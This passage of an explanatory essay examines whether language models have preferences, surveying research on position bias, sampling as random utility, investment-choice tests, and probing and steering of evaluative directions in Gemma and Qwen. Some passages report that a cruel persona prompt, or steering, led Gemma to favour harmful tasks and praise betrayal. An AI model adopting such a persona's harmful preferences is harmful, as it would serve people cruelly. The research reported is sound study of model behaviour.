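Models often favour an option because of its place in the prompt rather than its content, so Wang and colleagues randomized the order and adjusted their rankings to remove the effect. Given two equally ranked questions, six of the 20 models would choose the one in their favoured position at least 76 per cent of the time. More capable models' choices among questions formed fewer cycles. That trend weakened when the researchers left out the models with strong position effects, and for the occupational tasks it was no longer distinguishable from chance.

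A forced choice also hides the absence of a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them give a neutral answer, either "equal preference" or "depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48 to 100 per cent across models. Allowing neutral answers also greatly changed how well a model's stated values matched its choices. So a ranking built from forced choices may include many cases of picking without a preference, like the shopper's choice between identical tins.

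### Why sampling a word looks like maximizing utility

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then draws one token at random. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, the probability of drawing it is

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more random as it rises.

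Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is equivalent to a random utility model, which economists use for people whose ranking varies from one choice to the next. In such a model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random amount, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. For a language model, the total for token i is

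Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

where each εᵢ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right.

Suppose a model can only answer A or B, the logits are 3 and 1, and the temperature is 1. The sampling rule gives A a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹) = 20.1/22.8, or about 88 per cent. In the random utility model, A is chosen when 3 + ε_A is greater than 1 + ε_B, or equivalently when ε_B − ε_A is less than 2. The difference between two Gumbel draws is less than z with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), which is again 88 per cent for z = 2. At a temperature of 2, ε_B − ε_A has to be less than 1, so the probability of A falls to 73 per cent. With two options, the sampling rule is the Bradley-Terry formula with logits in place of a reward model's scores.

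The proof depends only on how the model samples, so even a network with random weights that produces gibberish has a random utility representation. A model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has one too. "Paris" has the highest utility only because it has the highest logit, and the logit may reflect nothing more than a prediction about text. Since every model that samples this way has such a representation, having one is no evidence that a model evaluates anything.

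Within a single prompt, a model's logits can't rank options in a cycle, because they are numbers. But across prompts, a model could favour A over B in one, B over C in another and C over A in a third. The sampling rule doesn't prevent this, so Buchanan and Foster tested for it.

### Twelve models choose investments

Buchanan and Foster showed twelve models small menus of investments, listing each one's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. In most tests, the researchers showed each menu in more than one order and averaged out the effect of position.

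| Test | What a model must do to pass | Scores (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Favour an investment with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as one investment gradually changes from worse than another to better | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles across separate pairs | 0.857 to 1.000 |
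| Reflexivity | Give both letters the same probability when they stand for the same investment | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between two investments the same when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

"Completeness" is a weaker condition here than it is for a ranking, because a model meets it by always answering A or B, even if it would have answered "neither" had that been an option.

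Most models failed reflexivity badly, and three scored 0.000. Offered two identical investments, they consistently chose by position, which loses no money. The failures of independence are more serious. A score of 0.122 means that a third option changes the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15, for instance from 2:1 to 30:1. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order in which a model ranks investments is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not.

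They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation (both in per cent) and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose a safe investment returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. At the lowest β the safe one is worth 5.6 and the risky one 8.9, so the model favours the risky one. At the highest β they are worth 4.5 and 0.5, and it favours the safe one.

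Unlike the proof about sampling, these results could have turned out differently, so they are evidence of a stable choice ordering over investments. They are weak evidence of a comparative evaluation, because a model could get the same scores by learning from financial writing which letter usually follows such a menu.

### A direction that predicts choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked inside Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B for evaluative representations, such as a state that encodes ice cream as good rather than as cold.

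Researchers had each model choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, including real users' requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and used its choices to fit a utility to each task. Then they showed the model one task at a time and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. The researchers adjusted the weights until the probe's scores came close to the utilities.

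With only two activations, 3 and 1, and weights of 2 and −1, the score would be 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Researchers can also push the activations in the direction the weights define, which is called steering. Adding half of each weight to its activation gives activations of 4 and 0.5, and the score rises to 7.5. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

Gilg and colleagues set three conditions for counting such a direction as an evaluative representation:

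- It predicts what the model prefers across different tasks and contexts.
- Its score for a task changes when the model's preference for that task changes.
- Steering along it changes what the model chooses.

On tasks the probe had not seen, its scores correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, where 1 would be perfect. If a model favours mathematics, a probe could do well just by recognizing mathematics, so the researchers also left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. Another probe, trained on a text encoder that represents only what a task says, did worse. In an earlier report on Gemma, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a text-only probe reached only 0.35 on new topics.

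To test the second condition, the researchers changed the model's preferences without changing the tasks. By default, Gemma's probe scored answers to harmless requests 4.52 points higher than answers to harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to be a man who delights in cruelty, the probe scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. The text-only probe, given the same conversations, still scored the harmless answers 1.01 points higher. The researchers also altered one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to add an interest or a dislike, then compared how far the score of each of 50 tasks moved. The score of the task on that subject moved furthest in 36 of 40 comparisons with Gemma and 26 of 28 with Qwen.

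For the third condition, researchers steered Gemma as it read two tasks, pushing one up and the other down. Gemma chose a task with a probability of about 1 per cent when they pushed it down and about 99 per cent when they pushed it up. Pushing equally hard in a random direction had no effect.

The results for Gemma are strong, but not all of them carry over to Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering barely changed Qwen's choices, even though Qwen's probe predicted choices better than Gemma's did. The gap between harmful and harmless answers reversed only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the score at the end of the answer. The gap shrank without changing sign in Qwen, and in Gemma when they read the score at the end of the request.

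Removing the direction from Gemma left 98 to 99 per cent of its choices unchanged. So the direction can control a choice, but Gemma doesn't need it to choose. The researchers think that many directions contribute to its choices. Steering might also make a task stand out without making it seem better. Gilg and colleagues argue that the direction doesn't only make the model follow its prompt more closely, since they could steer the cruel character into choosing harmless tasks, but they don't claim to have ruled out every explanation of this kind.

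### How well things are going

Another possible evaluation is of how well the system itself is doing. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han et al., 2026) reports a direction in a model's activations that seems to track how well the system is meeting its goals. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), the researchers trained a small model to move through a maze of emojis chosen to have no pleasant or unpleasant associations. One emoji earned a reward and another a penalty. The researchers then compared the activations from runs that ended on each, and the two outcomes corresponded to nearly opposite directions.

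Steering towards the penalty end made the model refuse more, backtrack more in its reasoning and report less confidence in its answers. Steering had the same effects on models that had never been trained in the maze, so the training apparently used a direction that already existed. The direction also tracked whether a model answered mathematics questions correctly. *The Value Axis* (2026) builds a similar direction from games in which a model guesses a hidden rule and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt.

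Such a state need not compare alternatives, just as a walker can realize she is lost without comparing two paths. Williams points out that states like this could also be beliefs, for instance about whether a goal has been met. They would then be more like a chess commentator's forecast than a player's ranking.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) comes closer to a preference by testing whether a good or bad state affects a later choice. A model wrote several short passages about two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2. The researchers then had it process the same text again and steered it in a positive or negative direction during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was identical in every condition, and only the stored results of the model's earlier processing differed.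 In five of seven models, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. Gemma-3-27B, which Gilg and colleagues could steer easily, was one of the two exceptions.

Berg and Kaiser compared versions of one family of models from different stages of training. The effect was nearly absent before the model had learned to act as an assistant, and appeared mainly when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. This suggests that such training can connect a model's good or bad states to its choices.

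### What each account of preference makes of this

Under the strong form of revealed preference theory, the rankings that Wang and colleagues report are the models' preferences wherever the choices fit a ranking. But the researchers found those rankings only after deciding that an option's position should not count. The models' choices alone can't justify that decision, just as the choices of Sen's polite guest alone can't show which differences mattered to the guest. Guala could accept the rankings as preferences more easily, since he requires only that some mechanism disposes a model to choose as it does.

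An interpretationist asks whether goals are the best explanation of what a system does. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think this depends on whether a chatbot's output is stable enough, and find the evidence from games suggestive but inconclusive. The similar rankings across 20 models strengthen the case for goals, while the effects of position and of irrelevant options weaken it.

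Gemma provides the best evidence of preference for a functionalist who accepts only adjustable variables. The researchers could change its choice by raising one task's score, much as an engineer could change a chess program's moves by raising the value of a bishop. The score also responds to a prompt about hating cheese without retraining, as the outcome learner responded when food lost its value. But the score is assigned to tasks, and nobody has shown that it depends on the consequences the model represents those tasks as having, so it could be a ranking of acts, like the score learner's.

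Even if Hausman extended his mentalist account beyond people, it would be unclear whether the score is a total evaluation. Gemma chooses almost exactly as before when this direction is removed, so the score is at most one of several states that fill that role. None of these experiments tests whether a model treats anything as relevant or is merely influenced by it.

### Whether the model or the character prefers

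The language model Gemma avoids harmful tasks by default but favours them when a prompt gives it a cruel character. Researchers call such a character a persona, and they also count a chatbot's default helpful assistant as one. The preferences may belong to the model, in which case its ranking can reverse whenever someone changes the prompt, or to the personas, in which case the assistant and the cruel character each have their own ranking.

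An economist could keep a single ranking for the model by counting "helping with a crime as the assistant" and "helping with a crime as the cruel character" as separate options. But then no reversal could count as inconsistent, which is also the problem with describing Iris's fruit by the week she bought it.

The network seems to reuse one way of representing a task as good across personas, while the persona determines which tasks are represented that way. The cruel character's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), yet predictions from the probe trained on the assistant correlated positively with them (+0.24). Steering along the probe's direction also shifted the choices of all six personas that Gilg and colleagues tried.

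If a model plays personas the way an actor plays parts, some ranking of its own should persist under every persona. An actor playing a thief reaches for the jewels, but she still has her own preferences about which parts to accept. Gilg and colleagues looked for traces of the assistant's ranking in their probes' predictions for other personas. They found about as much of it as of several other characters' rankings, and slightly less than of a mathematician's. This counts against the idea that the assistant is the actor playing the other personas, though there could still be an underlying ranking that the probes can't read.

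The sharing may also be limited to some models or some ways of creating a persona. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, the assistant's probe barely predicted the new character's utilities. The probe worked better for characters that other researchers had trained into a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Personas can be hard to tell apart. When Gemma was prompted to play a cruel persona and asked what makes a meaningful life, it refused to play the part and recommended empathy and growth. With the same prompt and positive steering, it answered in character and praised a well-timed betrayal. Someone who attributes preferences to personas therefore has to identify the persona from the model's behavior as well as its instructions.

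Berg and Kaiser found that steering affected the model's choice of zone about as much when the steered passages described another person's visit as when they described the model's own. The steering also shifted the model's predictions about what a third person, who had never been to either zone, would choose. It seems to have produced a state that marks the zone as good for anyone. Such a state can guide a choice without specifying whose experience was good or who is choosing.

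Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation primarily concern the language model, while questions about action concern the chatbot built on it. Gilg and colleagues' results fit this division, at least for the personas they created by prompting Gemma. The activations that favour a task are in the network, but a functionalist needs to know which persona is active to tell which task they favour. Anyone predicting Gemma's next choice needs to know this too. A ranking averaged over the assistant and the cruel character would not describe either persona.
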